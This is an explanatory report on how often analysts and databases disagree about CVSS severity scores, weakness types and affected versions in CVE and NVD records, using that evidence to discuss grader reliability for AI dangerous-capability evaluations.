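# Disagreement over vulnerability labels in CVE and NVD records, and what it implies for grading dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

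## What is being labelled, and how agreement is measured

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker read, change or disrupt something they shouldn't be able to. The security industry keeps shared public lists of these flaws so that organisations can discuss the same ones, and analysts label the entries with a severity score and a weakness type. These labels are expert judgements, so two competent analysts can read the same report and label it differently. Because the lists are public, anyone can count how often that happens.

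AI developers now rely on similar judgements. Many test whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and somebody has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. Outsiders see much less of these decisions than of vulnerability labelling. The vulnerability databases may therefore be useful evidence of how far expert graders agree, but only to the extent that people label similar things in the two fields.

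### From a bug report to a database entry

The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier and a short entry, the CVE record. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the programme with US government sponsorship. Other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), may also issue CVE records. Most are software vendors, and the others include research groups, open-source projects and bug bounty firms. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports that there were 458 CNAs in mid-2025.

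A reporter, usually whoever found the flaw, asks a suitable CNA for a CVE identifier. The CNA decides whether the report describes one vulnerability, several or none, and publishes any resulting records. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require each record to have a prose description, at least one product, at least one public reference and the vulnerability's type or cause. For the type, the rules recommend the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weakness types. A severity score is optional. The rules also state that the programme expects disagreement about what records contain, and they set up a dispute process for it.

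The record then passes to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a new record usually appears there within an hour. If it falls within the NVD's scope, which NIST narrowed in 2026, NIST staff then "enrich" it. They read the references and search the web, using only public material. They pick a CWE type from a reduced version of the catalogue, list the affected products, and rate the severity if nobody has done so or if they notice that an existing rating lacks support. A second experienced team member checks the result before NIST publishes it.

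A flaw in Webmin, a tool for administering servers through a web browser, shows who writes what. MITRE itself acted as the CNA. The description in MITRE's *CVE-2022-36446* (2022) is a single sentence, to the effect that a certain file in Webmin before version 1.997 "lacks HTML escaping for a UI command". Six links follow. MITRE entered "n/a" for the product and for the type of problem, and gave no severity score. (The current rules would not allow the missing product, but rule changes do not apply to records already published.)

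NIST's analysts added the missing weakness type and severity score. NIST's *CVE-2022-36446 Detail* (2022) lists the weakness type as CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping of output, with NIST as the source. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2022-36446* (2022), a copy of the NVD data in another database, also lists NIST as the source of the severity score, which is 9.8 out of 10, or critical.

Baines, in *Who to Trust?*, a post for the security company VulnCheck, called the score an error because an attacker has to log in before using the flaw. Correcting that lowers the score to 7.2, which is high but not critical. VulnCheck offers customers its own list of corrected scores, so it has a commercial reason to find mistakes in the NVD. But *CVE-2022-36446*, an entry in the database of another vendor, Wiz, supports Baines on the login requirement. It describes the attackers as authenticated users with access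 to Webmin's module for software package updates, who can use it to run operating-system commands.

Cybersecurity Help's *#VU71290 Cross-site scripting in Webmin* (2023) gives a third classification, cross-site scripting, in which a victim clicks a crafted link and the attacker's code runs in the victim's browser. It rates the risk low and states that the attacker needs no login. The same vulnerability thus received ratings of critical, high and low, and three different weakness types. The types most likely differ because the analysts read different material. MITRE's sentence about HTML escaping suggests cross-site scripting, while two of the links beneath it lead to exploit write-ups with "Remote Code Execution" and "Command Injection" in their titles.

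### Eight ratings and one score

The 9.8 and the 7.2 are both scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit FIRST owns and manages. In CVSS version 3.1, analysts rate a vulnerability on eight base metrics. Each rating stands for a fixed number, and an equation turns the numbers into a score from 0 to 10. The set of eight ratings is called the CVSS vector.

| Base metric | What the analyst rates | Possible ratings |
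|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote from the target the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | How much access the attacker must already hold | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether some other person has to do something first | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
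| Scope (S) | Whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information the attacker can obtain | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the component out of service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

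Scope has no number of its own. It selects between two versions of the equation, and a changed scope also raises the numbers for Low and High privileges. With scope unchanged, the calculation runs:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounding up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10 (and a score of 0 if there is no impact)

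The score then determines the severity band, which is low for 0.1 to 3.9, medium for 4.0 to 6.9, high for 7.0 to 8.9, and critical for 9.0 and above.

NIST gave the Webmin flaw the most severe rating on seven of the eight metrics: Network for Attack Vector, Low for Attack Complexity, None for both Privileges Required and User Interaction, and High for all three kinds of impact. It rated the eighth, Scope, Unchanged. (In the usual shorthand, this vector begins AV:N/AC:L/PR:N.) The impact score of 5.87 and exploitability score of 3.89 add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Changing only Privileges Required, from None to High, leaves impact the same but lowers exploitability to 1.23. The total is then 7.11, which rounds up to 7.2, below the critical band.

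Privileges Required can also be set to Low, the middle option, which gives a score of 8.8. FIRST reserves High for significant control, such as an administrator's, and Low for the basic capabilities of an ordinary user. An account that can only manage software packages on a server fits neither definition well, so even analysts who agree that the attacker needs a login could differ by 1.6 points. Webmin now asks people who report flaws to state whether the attacker needs a login, in what role and with access to which modules. An analyst would need those facts to settle the rating, but MITRE's one-sentence description includes none of them.

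Zhang and colleagues give another example like the Webmin case. For CVE-2023-7063, the NVD and the CNA, a company called Wordfence, differed only on User Interaction, but their scores fell in different bands. Two analysts can also reach the same score with different ratings, because the eight metrics allow 2,592 vectors but at most 101 scores. Any figure for how often analysts disagree therefore depends on whether it compares vectors, scores or bands. Comparing vectors is the strictest test, and comparing bands is the most lenient.

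FIRST intends a vulnerability to get the same CVSS score no matter who scores it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) explains that this matters in practice because companies use the scores to decide what to fix and how soon. Too high a score pulls staff away from more urgent work, and too low a score can leave a dangerous vulnerability unfixed for months.

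### Dangerous-capability items

A dangerous-capability item is one question or task in a test of whether an AI model could help cause severe harm. The model might have to break into a practice server and retrieve a secret string of text, or explain why a laboratory procedure failed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such tests in chemistry and biology. It notes that AI companies' safety policies and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI rely on these tests. Its checklist of what companies should disclose gives a good idea of how many human decisions go into a single percentage score.

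Whoever chooses a test item makes the first judgement, which is that the task represents a real danger. A textbook chemistry question may be very easy to grade but have little bearing on whether a model could help a poisoner. McCaslin and colleagues want each report to explain which capability and threat its test addresses.

Next, somebody writes the answer key, or a rubric listing what a good answer must contain. A mistake at this stage is worse than one by a careless grader, because everyone who follows the key or rubric will repeat it. The checklist covers how the criteria were developed and what quality control they went through.

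A person or a program then does the grading. The program may be another language model (a model judge) or an execution check, which looks for an observable effect such as the captured secret. How much judgement grading takes depends heavily on the question format. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Marking a multiple-choice answer takes no judgement, because all the judgement went into writing the key. With open-ended questions, a grader has to decide whether an answer that the key's author did not anticipate is good enough. The checklist covers how far human graders agreed with one another and whether anyone compared model judges with humans or with other automated graders.

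Last, somebody compares the total with a capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator has said stronger safeguards are required. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. The threshold divides a range of scores into categories, as the 9.0 line divides high from critical severity in CVSS. A model's total may be so close to the threshold that two or three disputed answers determine whether the model reaches it.

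Everyone who scores vulnerabilities under CVSS 3.1 uses the same eight metrics, equation and severity bands, and exercises judgement mainly in rating each metric. AI developers have no shared equation for dangerous-capability evaluations. They often write their own tests and sometimes alter the public ones they borrow, so two companies' graders may be judging different things.

### Measuring agreement

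Suppose two graders read the same 100 model answers and flag those in which the model succeeded at something dangerous. (The numbers are invented.)

| | B flags | B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **A clears** | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items to which both graders give the same label, here 2 + 92 out of 100, or 94%. Even agreement this high is weak evidence that the graders are good, because each clears 95 of the 100 answers, and two people who clear nearly everything will agree nearly all the time regardless of how well they grade.

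Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, 94%, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Each grader flags 5% of answers, so by chance they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% and both clear 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, which makes pₑ 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

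Raw agreement mostly reflects the easy cases. A and B agreed on only 2 of the 8 answers that at least one of them flagged. A third grader who cleared all 100 answers without reading them would agree with A on 95, one more than B does, but would have a kappa of 0 with A. Comparing success rates would not reveal the disagreement either, because A and B would each report 5% despite disagreeing on 6 answers.

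Kappa varies with prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to the class of interest, which makes it hard to compare across fields. Two graders might each catch 90% of real successes, correctly clear 98% of failures, and make their mistakes independently. If half the answers are real successes, their raw agreement is about 89% and their kappa is 0.78. If only 2% are, raw agreement rises to 96% and kappa falls to 0.42, even though the graders are just as skilled. Comparing a kappa from a database full of critical vulnerabilities with one from a test that models almost always fail therefore also requires the underlying counts.

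Kappa in this form handles two labellers and treats every disagreement alike. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It takes any number of labellers, tolerates missing labels, and has versions for ordered scales in which a clash between low and critical counts for more than one between high and critical. Its formula works from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels among the items. For the 100 answers, Dₒ is 0.06 and Dₑ is about 0.095, which again gives 0.37.

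Numerical scores, such as CVSS scores or points on a rubric, call for the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items and not from the labellers:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + labeller variance)

Labeller variance here includes both a labeller's general harshness and one-off errors. If the items' true scores have a variance of 4 and labellers add a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.8. If the same labellers score more similar items, whose true scores have a variance of 0.5, the ICC drops to 0.33. This is another form of the prevalence problem. Some versions of the ICC also ignore constant differences, so two labellers count as fully agreeing even if one always scores a point higher than the other. Ignoring these differences is reasonable if only the ranking matters, but it is a poor choice where a score of 9.0 triggers an emergency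 patch.

### Reliability and validity

All of these statistics measure reliability, meaning whether labellers give the same answer. A high kappa does not establish validity, which is whether the answer is right. Two analysts who score the Webmin flaw from MITRE's sentence alone might well both choose None for Privileges Required, because the sentence does not mention a login. They would then agree perfectly on a score that is too high. NIST's second reviewer can catch slips but works from the same public material as the first. Similarly, two graders with the same faulty answer key, or two model judges with the same blind spot, can agree on a wrong answer.

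In both fields, the standard for measuring validity is often just more expert opinion. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested whether the CVSS equation is valid. They had 12 members of the group that maintains CVSS compare the severity of 66 vectors, which cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD, and merged the answers by a voting procedure. The official scores were on average 0.13 points from the nearest set of scores fully consistent with the merged opinion, and never more than 0.40 points away. This close match means that analysts' ratings matter far more to a disputed score than the formula does, but it shows only that the equation matches what its maintainers think. The study did not address whether flaws that score 9.8 do more damage in practice than flaws that score 7.2.

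A study's reference label is the one it treats as correct, whether or not it is true. When researchers compare analysts with the NVD, they use the NVD's label as the reference, so "accuracy" in their results means agreement with the NVD. An execution check gives a firmer reference, though for a narrower question. For example, a captured secret proves that the model got into the practice server, but it doesn't show how much the model would help a criminal attack a real one.

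If every answer is either a success or a failure, one grader must be wrong each time two graders differ, so the number of disagreements is the minimum number of mistakes. In the invented example, the graders disagree on six answers, so they made at least six mistakes between them. They may have made more, because both could be wrong about any of the 94 answers on which they agree.

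## How often databases disagree about the same vulnerability

When a CNA and the NVD both score a vulnerability, they usually give it different scores. Zhang and colleagues compared 43,997 records that had a CVSS 3.1 score from each, and the scores differed on 26,931, or 61%. These records date from before February 2025, when NIST still aimed to score every vulnerability itself. NIST has since dropped that aim, so there are fewer disagreements to observe and recent figures are harder to interpret.

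### Counting the differences

Zhang and colleagues collected 191,009 CVEs with CVSS 3.1 vectors. CNAs had scored 72,122 of them, and the NVD had also scored 44,180 of those. They compared two vectors by counting how many of the eight metrics differ, a measure called the Hamming distance.

NIST's vector for the Webmin flaw (scored 9.8) and the one Baines preferred (7.2) have a distance of 1. Changing Availability from High to None in NIST's vector also gives a distance of 1, but lowers the score only to 9.1, which is still critical. The distance counts the judgements analysts made differently, without measuring how much those differences would matter to somebody deciding what to patch.

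The study reports its results in two settings. "Pairwise" uses only the 44,180 records with two scores. "Consumer-View" uses all 72,122 records with a CNA score and assumes that the NVD agrees wherever it has published no score of its own. The researchers reason that many people who download the data will read it that way. NVD analysts told them that readers may take a lone CNA score as accepted by the NVD if the NVD has marked the record "Analyzed". The researchers apply the assumption to every lone CNA score, regardless of the record's status, and acknowledge that this may overestimate agreement. The assumption sets the distance to 0 for the 27,942 records (39% of the total) that the NVD had not scored.

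Zhang and colleagues then took each CNA's median distance across its records. In the Pairwise setting, 194 of 266 CNAs (73%) had a median of at least 1, meaning that at least half of the CNA's vectors differed from the NVD's. In the Consumer-View setting, 139 of 288 CNAs (48%) did.

Both percentages count organisations, not vulnerabilities. A CNA with a dozen records counts as much as GitHub, which has 5,441 records with two scores. A CNA also counts as agreeing even if its vectors differ from the NVD's 49% of the time. The share of individual records that disagree is easier to interpret. It is 61% among records with two scores, and about 37% if records with only a CNA score are included and counted as agreement.

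### Which ratings differ, and whose

Zhang and colleagues also publish counts for each metric at 20 large CNAs, covering 33,831 records with two scores. Added together, the counts give these rates of disagreement:

| Metric | All 20 CNAs | Without VulDB |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 26% | 17% |
| Availability | 23% | 17% |
| Integrity | 22% | 17% |
| Privileges Required | 18% | 13% |
| Scope | 14% | 12% |
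| Attack Complexity | 11% | 12% |
| User Interaction | 10% | 11% |
| Attack Vector | 5% | 5% |

The three impact metrics differ most often and Attack Vector differs least. The paper's abstract emphasises Attack Complexity and User Interaction alongside impact, but analysts differ on Privileges Required more often than on either. (The emphasis seems to come from the paper's regressions, which look at what kinds of CNA diverge on each metric.)

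The second column leaves out VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, because it has a large effect on the totals. VulDB accounts for 14% of the records but 31% of the differences. Its median distance from the NVD is 3, the highest of the 20. VulDB and the NVD gave different Confidentiality ratings on 82% of their shared records and different Privileges Required ratings on 49%, but they differed on Attack Complexity and User Interaction only 2% to 3% of the time. Careless scoring would probably spread the differences more evenly, so VulDB more likely has its own consistent way of rating impact.

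Several other CNAs also disagreed with the NVD much more on some metrics than on others. Wordfence and the NVD differed on User Interaction in 45% of cases but on Privileges Required in only 3%. The chipmaker Qualcomm differed from the NVD on Privileges Required in 46% of cases and on User Interaction in less than 1%. Intel's differences were concentrated in Attack Complexity, at 50%.

Oracle, at the opposite extreme from VulDB, differed from the NVD only five times across 335 records and all eight metrics, so at least 330 of the vectors were identical. Part of the agreement in these data may come from one analyst following another rather than from independent judgment. NVD analysts can read a CNA's published score and any accompanying reasoning, and the researchers were told that published explanations help the NVD reach the same vector as some CNAs.

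The level of agreement depends heavily on whether one compares single metrics or whole vectors. Averaged over the eight metrics, the 20 CNAs and the NVD gave the same rating 84% of the time. If agreement on each metric were independent of the others, whole vectors would match only about 24% of the time. A score that combines eight fairly reliable judgements can therefore be quite unreliable, and so can a rubric with eight items. The 84% is also not corrected for chance agreement. The counts don't show how often each side chose each rating, so they can't be used to calculate a kappa, and the high agreement on Attack Vector may partly reflect how many flaws attackers can reach over a network.

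### Identical descriptions, different scores

An organisation's scores can also be inconsistent with its own earlier ones, which Zhang and colleagues call self-divergence. They group a source's CVEs by identical description and call a group divergent if any two vectors in it differ.

Microsoft had 291 such groups as a CNA, and 207 of them (71%) were divergent. CNA analysts objected that many descriptions are templates, so the same sentence may cover quite different flaws. The researchers then also required the CVEs in a group to share a weakness type, vendor and product, and Microsoft's divergent groups fell from 207 to 75. Part of that drop occurred because the stricter rule split many groups into single records, which can't diverge. Of the 159 groups left, 47% were still divergent. The NVD's scores for the same Microsoft vulnerabilities diverged in 55% of groups under the looser rule and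 39% under the stricter one.

Microsoft was thus somewhat less consistent than the NVD, while Cisco was more consistent. Under the stricter rule, 10% of Cisco's groups were divergent, compared with 22% when the NVD scored the same vulnerabilities. Only seven CNAs had enough groups for this comparison, so it is weak evidence about the other 280 or so.

When entries with the same description have different scores, the mistake may be in the description rather than the scores. Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *The Flaw Within*, searched the March 2023 NVD and found 2,234 groups of identically described entries, 528 of which (24%) had inconsistent scores. One group covered three flaws in HPE Data Protector, a backup product. All three entries had the same sentence about remote code execution, but their scores were 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. The researchers read the linked write-ups and found that only one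 flaw allowed remote code execution. Another let a remote attacker crash the software, and the third let a local user gain extra privileges. All three scores were right, but two of the descriptions were wrong, probably because somebody had copied and pasted the text.

The other case involved two cross-site scripting flaws. Both descriptions mention "persuading a user to click a crafted link", but one entry had a User Interaction rating of None, which contradicts its description.

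Zhang, Cai and colleagues also used language-processing software to group descriptions that had the same meaning but different wording. This raised the number of inconsistent entries to 12,866, about 10% of those they examined. The number is a rough estimate, because the software's groupings matched the researchers' own only 79% of the time in a test. Privileges Required was the most common source of inconsistency in both searches.

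### Weakness types

Disagreement over weakness types is harder to count because the types form a hierarchy and some overlap, so two different labels may both be reasonable. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, tried to separate reasonable differences from errors. They examined 15,556 CVEs in open-source software, for which the code and the fix are public.

Their tool, CWEAgent, uses a language model to read the advisory, the fix and the vulnerable code, and to choose one of the 842 types that MITRE allows analysts to assign. If its choice differs from the NVD's label, a model from a different developer judges whether the NVD's label is defensible. The reference label here comes from a model's reading of the evidence, not from a second database.

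| Result | Share of CVEs |
|---|---|
| Same type | 49.7% |
| Overlapping types, such as one broader than the other | 25.0% |
| Different types, but the NVD's is defensible | 6.4% |
| The evidence contradicts the NVD's type | 3.6% |
| The NVD is right and the tool is wrong | 15.3% |

The 49.7% figure makes the NVD's labels look worse than they are. More than 16% of the labels are broad types that MITRE discourages or prohibits, such as "improper input validation". The tool can't choose these, so they never match. Leaving them out raises the share of exact matches to roughly 59%. Two of the researchers also checked by hand all 564 labels that the tool flagged as contradicted by the evidence, and confirmed 434 of them as errors, or 2.8% of the whole sample. The tool will have missed some errors too, since its second stage caught 84% of known mislabels in a test. Even allowing for those, clear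 errors make up only a few per cent of the labels, while almost a third are defensible but not the best fit.

Agreement between labels depends heavily on the kind of flaw. Labels matched exactly for 89% of the CVEs that the NVD lists as cross-site scripting, but for only 26% of those listed as incorrect authorisation. Severity made almost no difference, with exact matches for 49% of critical vulnerabilities and 50% of medium ones. Nong and colleagues also conclude that errors have become more common, rising from 1–3% of labels in 2017 and 2018 to 3–6% since 2021. The evidence for a trend is weak, because the error rate was highest in 2019, at 6.1%, and is 3.1% for 2026.

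The audit gives a few examples of direct conflicts between a CNA and the NVD but doesn't measure how often they occur. CVE-2024-25618 concerns software that lets people log in through an outside service. The software matched new logins to existing accounts by email address alone, so an attacker could take over somebody's account. The CNA labelled this improper authentication, and the NVD labelled it missing authentication. The CNA's label fits better because the outside service does check who the user is. The record for CVE-2024-42477 first appeared with the correct label, but NVD enrichment added a second, unsupported label three days later.

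A simple count of such conflicts would exaggerate the disagreement, because the NVD's reduced CWE catalogue lacks some of the types that CNAs use. For instance, it has no entry for heap-based buffer overflows, so an NVD analyst who agrees with a CNA that a flaw is one must still record it as an out-of-bounds write.

### Affected products and versions

An organisation also needs to know whether its own version of the software is vulnerable, but popular databases can list different vulnerable versions for the same flaw. Zhang, Cai and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dong and colleagues as evidence of this. They also cite work that found misspelt product names and incomplete product lists within the NVD.

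CNA and NVD records are hard to compare partly because they list affected products in different formats. A CNA can list the vendor, product and affected versions in the CVE record. NIST's analysts write their own entry using standardised product names, with version ranges and sometimes conditions such as "only when running on Windows". According to *Make Sense of It All* (2026), a post by BaseFortify, which sells vulnerability monitoring, the NVD now displays the CNA's list much more visibly. This should make comparison easier when both lists exist, but often only one does. For CVE-2026-12576, which affects a Delta device, the CNA lists versions up to 1.06.00 as affected and the NVD has no entry of its own.

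### The fall after January 2025

Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on data from February 2025 to March 2026, and disagreement appeared to fall sharply. In the new data, 27 of 174 CNAs (16%) had a median distance of at least 1, compared with 48% before. The researchers suggest that better descriptions may be responsible. Descriptions of ten words or fewer fell from over 20% of the total to 2.4%.

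But the 16% is a Consumer-View figure, and the paper gives no Pairwise figure for the later period. Consumer-View treats a missing NVD score as agreement, so disagreement will appear to fall whenever the NVD scores fewer records. Suppose a CNA has 100 records and the NVD disagrees with 70% of the vectors it checks. If the NVD checks all 100, 70 differ and the median number of differences per record is at least 1. If it checks only 60, 42 differ, the other 58 count as agreement, and the median drops to 0, even though neither the CNA nor the NVD has changed how it scores. If the NVD disagrees 61% of the time, it has to check more than 82% of the CNA's records for the median to reach 1.

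The NVD probably did score fewer of these records. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) dates the change to June 2025, when NIST adopted a "gap-filling" approach under which it would no longer score a vulnerability that someone else had already scored. That period covers ten of the fourteen months in the later sample. The change was informal, and NIST told the auditors that it continued to check outside scores. But in an April 2026 announcement, NIST said it had "until now" scored every submission itself. The two accounts can't both be fully right, and a monthly count of second scores would settle the matter.

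The results for individual CNAs are also ambiguous. After January 2025, only two of the 20 largest CNAs still had a median of at least 1. VulDB stayed at 3, and Samsung's mobile division fell from 2 to 1. A CNA can't have a median that high unless the NVD scored at least half of its records, so the NVD must have kept scoring these two CNAs' records and disagreeing with them. For the other 18, a median of 0 could mean that the NVD agreed with the CNA's scores or that it didn't score the records.

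Better descriptions may still have helped, and Samsung's fall is some evidence of a real improvement. But in the researchers' breakdown by length, identically described vulnerabilities received different vectors more often after January 2025 than before, both for descriptions of 10 to 20 words and for those of 20 to 30 words. The fall from 48% to 16% therefore probably reflects both improvement and missing data, in unknown proportions.

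### Fewer second scores

NIST made the change official on 15 April 2026, when it announced that it would no longer routinely score vulnerabilities that the CNA had already scored, though anyone may request a separate score by email (NIST, 2026). It would also stop trying to enrich every record. Records that don't meet its priority criteria still appear in the NVD, labelled "not scheduled". NIST moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into the same category.

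The reason was the volume of submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. The Office of Inspector General traces the backlog to February 2024, when the contract for the NVD's analysts lapsed. By the end of 2025, the backlog exceeded 27,000 vulnerabilities. In May 2026, the auditors expected more than 60,000 new vulnerabilities over the year, but *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that the total had already passed 100,000.

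The auditors had questioned whether NIST still needed to calculate severity scores. By August 2025, nearly 80% of participants in the CVE Program included scores in their submissions, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was scoring the rest. The auditors estimated that NIST could put about $800,000 to better use over two years by cutting back on scoring. Cutting back is sensible if the purpose is to give each vulnerability a score, but the duplicate scores also let researchers measure disagreement on tens of thousands of records, and nobody has announced a replacement.

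The second scores that NIST still produces will be unrepresentative, because users are most likely to request one when they doubt the CNA's score, and NIST's analysts step in when they notice that a rating lacks support. For records after April 2026, a Pairwise figure would therefore tend to overstate disagreement and a Consumer-View figure would understate it, so neither would be comparable with the 61% from earlier records.

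RogoLabs' tracker, which compares NVD scores with those in GitHub's advisory database, has similar gaps. According to RogoLabs' *Methodology*, only about 4.5% of the CVEs in the tracker's data have scores from both. In about 7% of the conflicts the tracker records, the score attributed to the NVD is actually the CNA's, which the NVD passed along without analysing the vulnerability.

Fewer second scores also mean fewer discrepancies that could prompt someone to recheck a CVE. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reported that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs still reached the NVD, though a second analyst working from the same public text might well have believed them too.

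NIST is reconsidering how the NVD should work. On 12 August 2026 it published a request for comment with 30 questions and a deadline of 13 October (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). NIST asks whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an AI-driven environment (American National Standards Institute, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026). It also lists inconsistent data quality among the problems it faces (CyberScoop, *NIST wants to overhaul its vulnerability database for the AI age*). In a reply from the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to the CVE system (*The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*).

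NIST has begun using an AI agent workflow to help enrich NVD records, and its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) advertised a September session on the workflow and its early results. If such agents start drafting the NVD's severity ratings and weakness types, comparing the NVD with a CNA will partly measure how closely a model agrees with a human analyst. Researchers would then need to know which labels a model had drafted before comparing new disagreement rates with old ones.

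## What happens when analysts score the same description

Two databases may score a flaw differently because their analysts read different material. Experiments can rule this out by giving everyone the same description, and can also keep participants from seeing each other's answers. Any remaining disagreement comes from how people read the text and apply the scoring rules.

### 196 analysts and eight vulnerabilities

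In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work, typically for about five years. They randomly assigned 97 participants to score one set of four vulnerabilities and 99 to score another. Everyone read a short description of each vulnerability and rated the eight CVSS 3.1 metrics in an online calculator.

The researchers deliberately chose contentious cases, so their results probably overstate disagreement about vulnerabilities in general. They asked experienced users which common types of flaw people argue about, then picked two cases of cross-site scripting, one of SQL injection (smuggling commands into a database), two involving malicious PDF files, and a banking app that doesn't check which server it is connecting to. The last two were "security deficiencies", which help an attacker but do no damage alone.

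In one description, participants read that a version of Open edX, a platform for online courses, was vulnerable to reflected cross-site scripting (the crafted-link kind) and that the attacker needed no login. The NVD scores this flaw 6.1, or medium. *CVSS – Main Survey – Results* (2023), the tables that the researchers released with their paper, shows that 3 of the 97 participants scored it zero, 3 low, 49 medium, 31 high and 11 critical.

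To find how often two randomly chosen participants agree, count the ways of picking a first and a second person, which is 97 × 96, or 9,312. Both people chose medium in 49 × 48 of these. Doing the same for every band gives:

(3×2 + 3×2 + 49×48 + 31×30 + 11×10) / (97×96) = 3,404 / 9,312 ≈ 37%

The same calculation works for each metric:

| What two participants must agree on | Share of pairs that agree |
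|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 92% |
| Privileges Required | 90% |
| Attack Complexity | 78% |
| User Interaction | 62% |
| Scope | 52% |
| Availability | 47% |
| Integrity | 42% |
| Confidentiality | 39% |
| Severity band | 37% |
| Severity band, allowing a difference of one band | 80% |

The tables don't include whole vectors, but two people can't match on all eight metrics more often than they match on Confidentiality, so agreement on the full vector is at most 39%. If the eight ratings were independent, full-vector agreement would be under 2%.

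Open edX was not unusual. Agreement on the band ranged from 32% to 51% across the eight vulnerabilities and averaged 41%. On single metrics, pairs of analysts agreed 63% of the time on average, compared with 84% for the NVD and the 20 large CNAs in the previous section. Analysts given the same text did not agree more often than the databases do, although the databases contain many easier cases and their analysts can sometimes see each other's scores.

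The agreement looks even worse after correcting for chance. Shuffling all the severity bands among the eight vulnerabilities would produce 35% agreement, so the observed 41% gives a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.09. Treating the bands as evenly spaced steps, so that near misses count as smaller disagreements, raises alpha to 0.16. But all eight flaws have scores between 5.3 and 8.8 in the NVD or the CVSS documentation, which leaves little real variation for participants to detect. They would surely do better at telling a trivial flaw from a catastrophic one.

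### Where the ratings split

Wunder and colleagues also checked some answers against the CVSS documentation. They focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, because these depend least on knowing the particular product. Each participant gave five ratings that the researchers could mark right or wrong. In the first group, all five were choices between two options, and participants got 2.8 right on average, compared with 2.5 expected from random guessing.

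Scope accounted for much of the disagreement. According to the documentation, it should be Changed for the two cross-site scripting flaws and Unchanged for the SQL injection and the two PDF flaws. Between 35% and 39% of participants chose Changed for each of the five, so their answers barely depended on which flaw they were scoring.

Participants disagreed about User Interaction for stored cross-site scripting, in which malicious code sits on a page and runs for everyone who opens it. The documentation counts visiting the page as interaction, but 40 of 97 participants answered None. Only 24 answered None for the reflected version, where the victim clicks a link. Participants also disagreed about Attack Vector for the PDF flaws. The documentation gives Local for the flaw in Adobe Acrobat, which 60% of participants chose, and Network for the one in Google Chrome, which 71% chose.

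These splits affected the severity band even when most participants found the description clear. For the SQL injection flaw, 84% of participants called the description clear and 75% felt fully confident in their score, yet pairs of participants agreed on the band only 39% of the time. The NVD's score is 7.2, near the bottom of the high band. Changing only Scope raises it to 9.1 (critical), and changing only Attack Complexity lowers it to 6.6 (medium). Of the 97 participants, 34 chose a changed Scope and 17 chose High for Attack Complexity.

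The participants scored each vulnerability alone, from a description of a few sentences. They reported that in their jobs a typical score involves three people, and 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores. Analysts in a company usually also know the product.

### Scoring the same flaw nine months later

Nine months after the main survey, 59 participants rescored two of their original vulnerabilities, along with two new ones that served as distractors. This follow-up measured how consistent people were with themselves. Of the participants, 68% put at least one of the two original vulnerabilities in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so people had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

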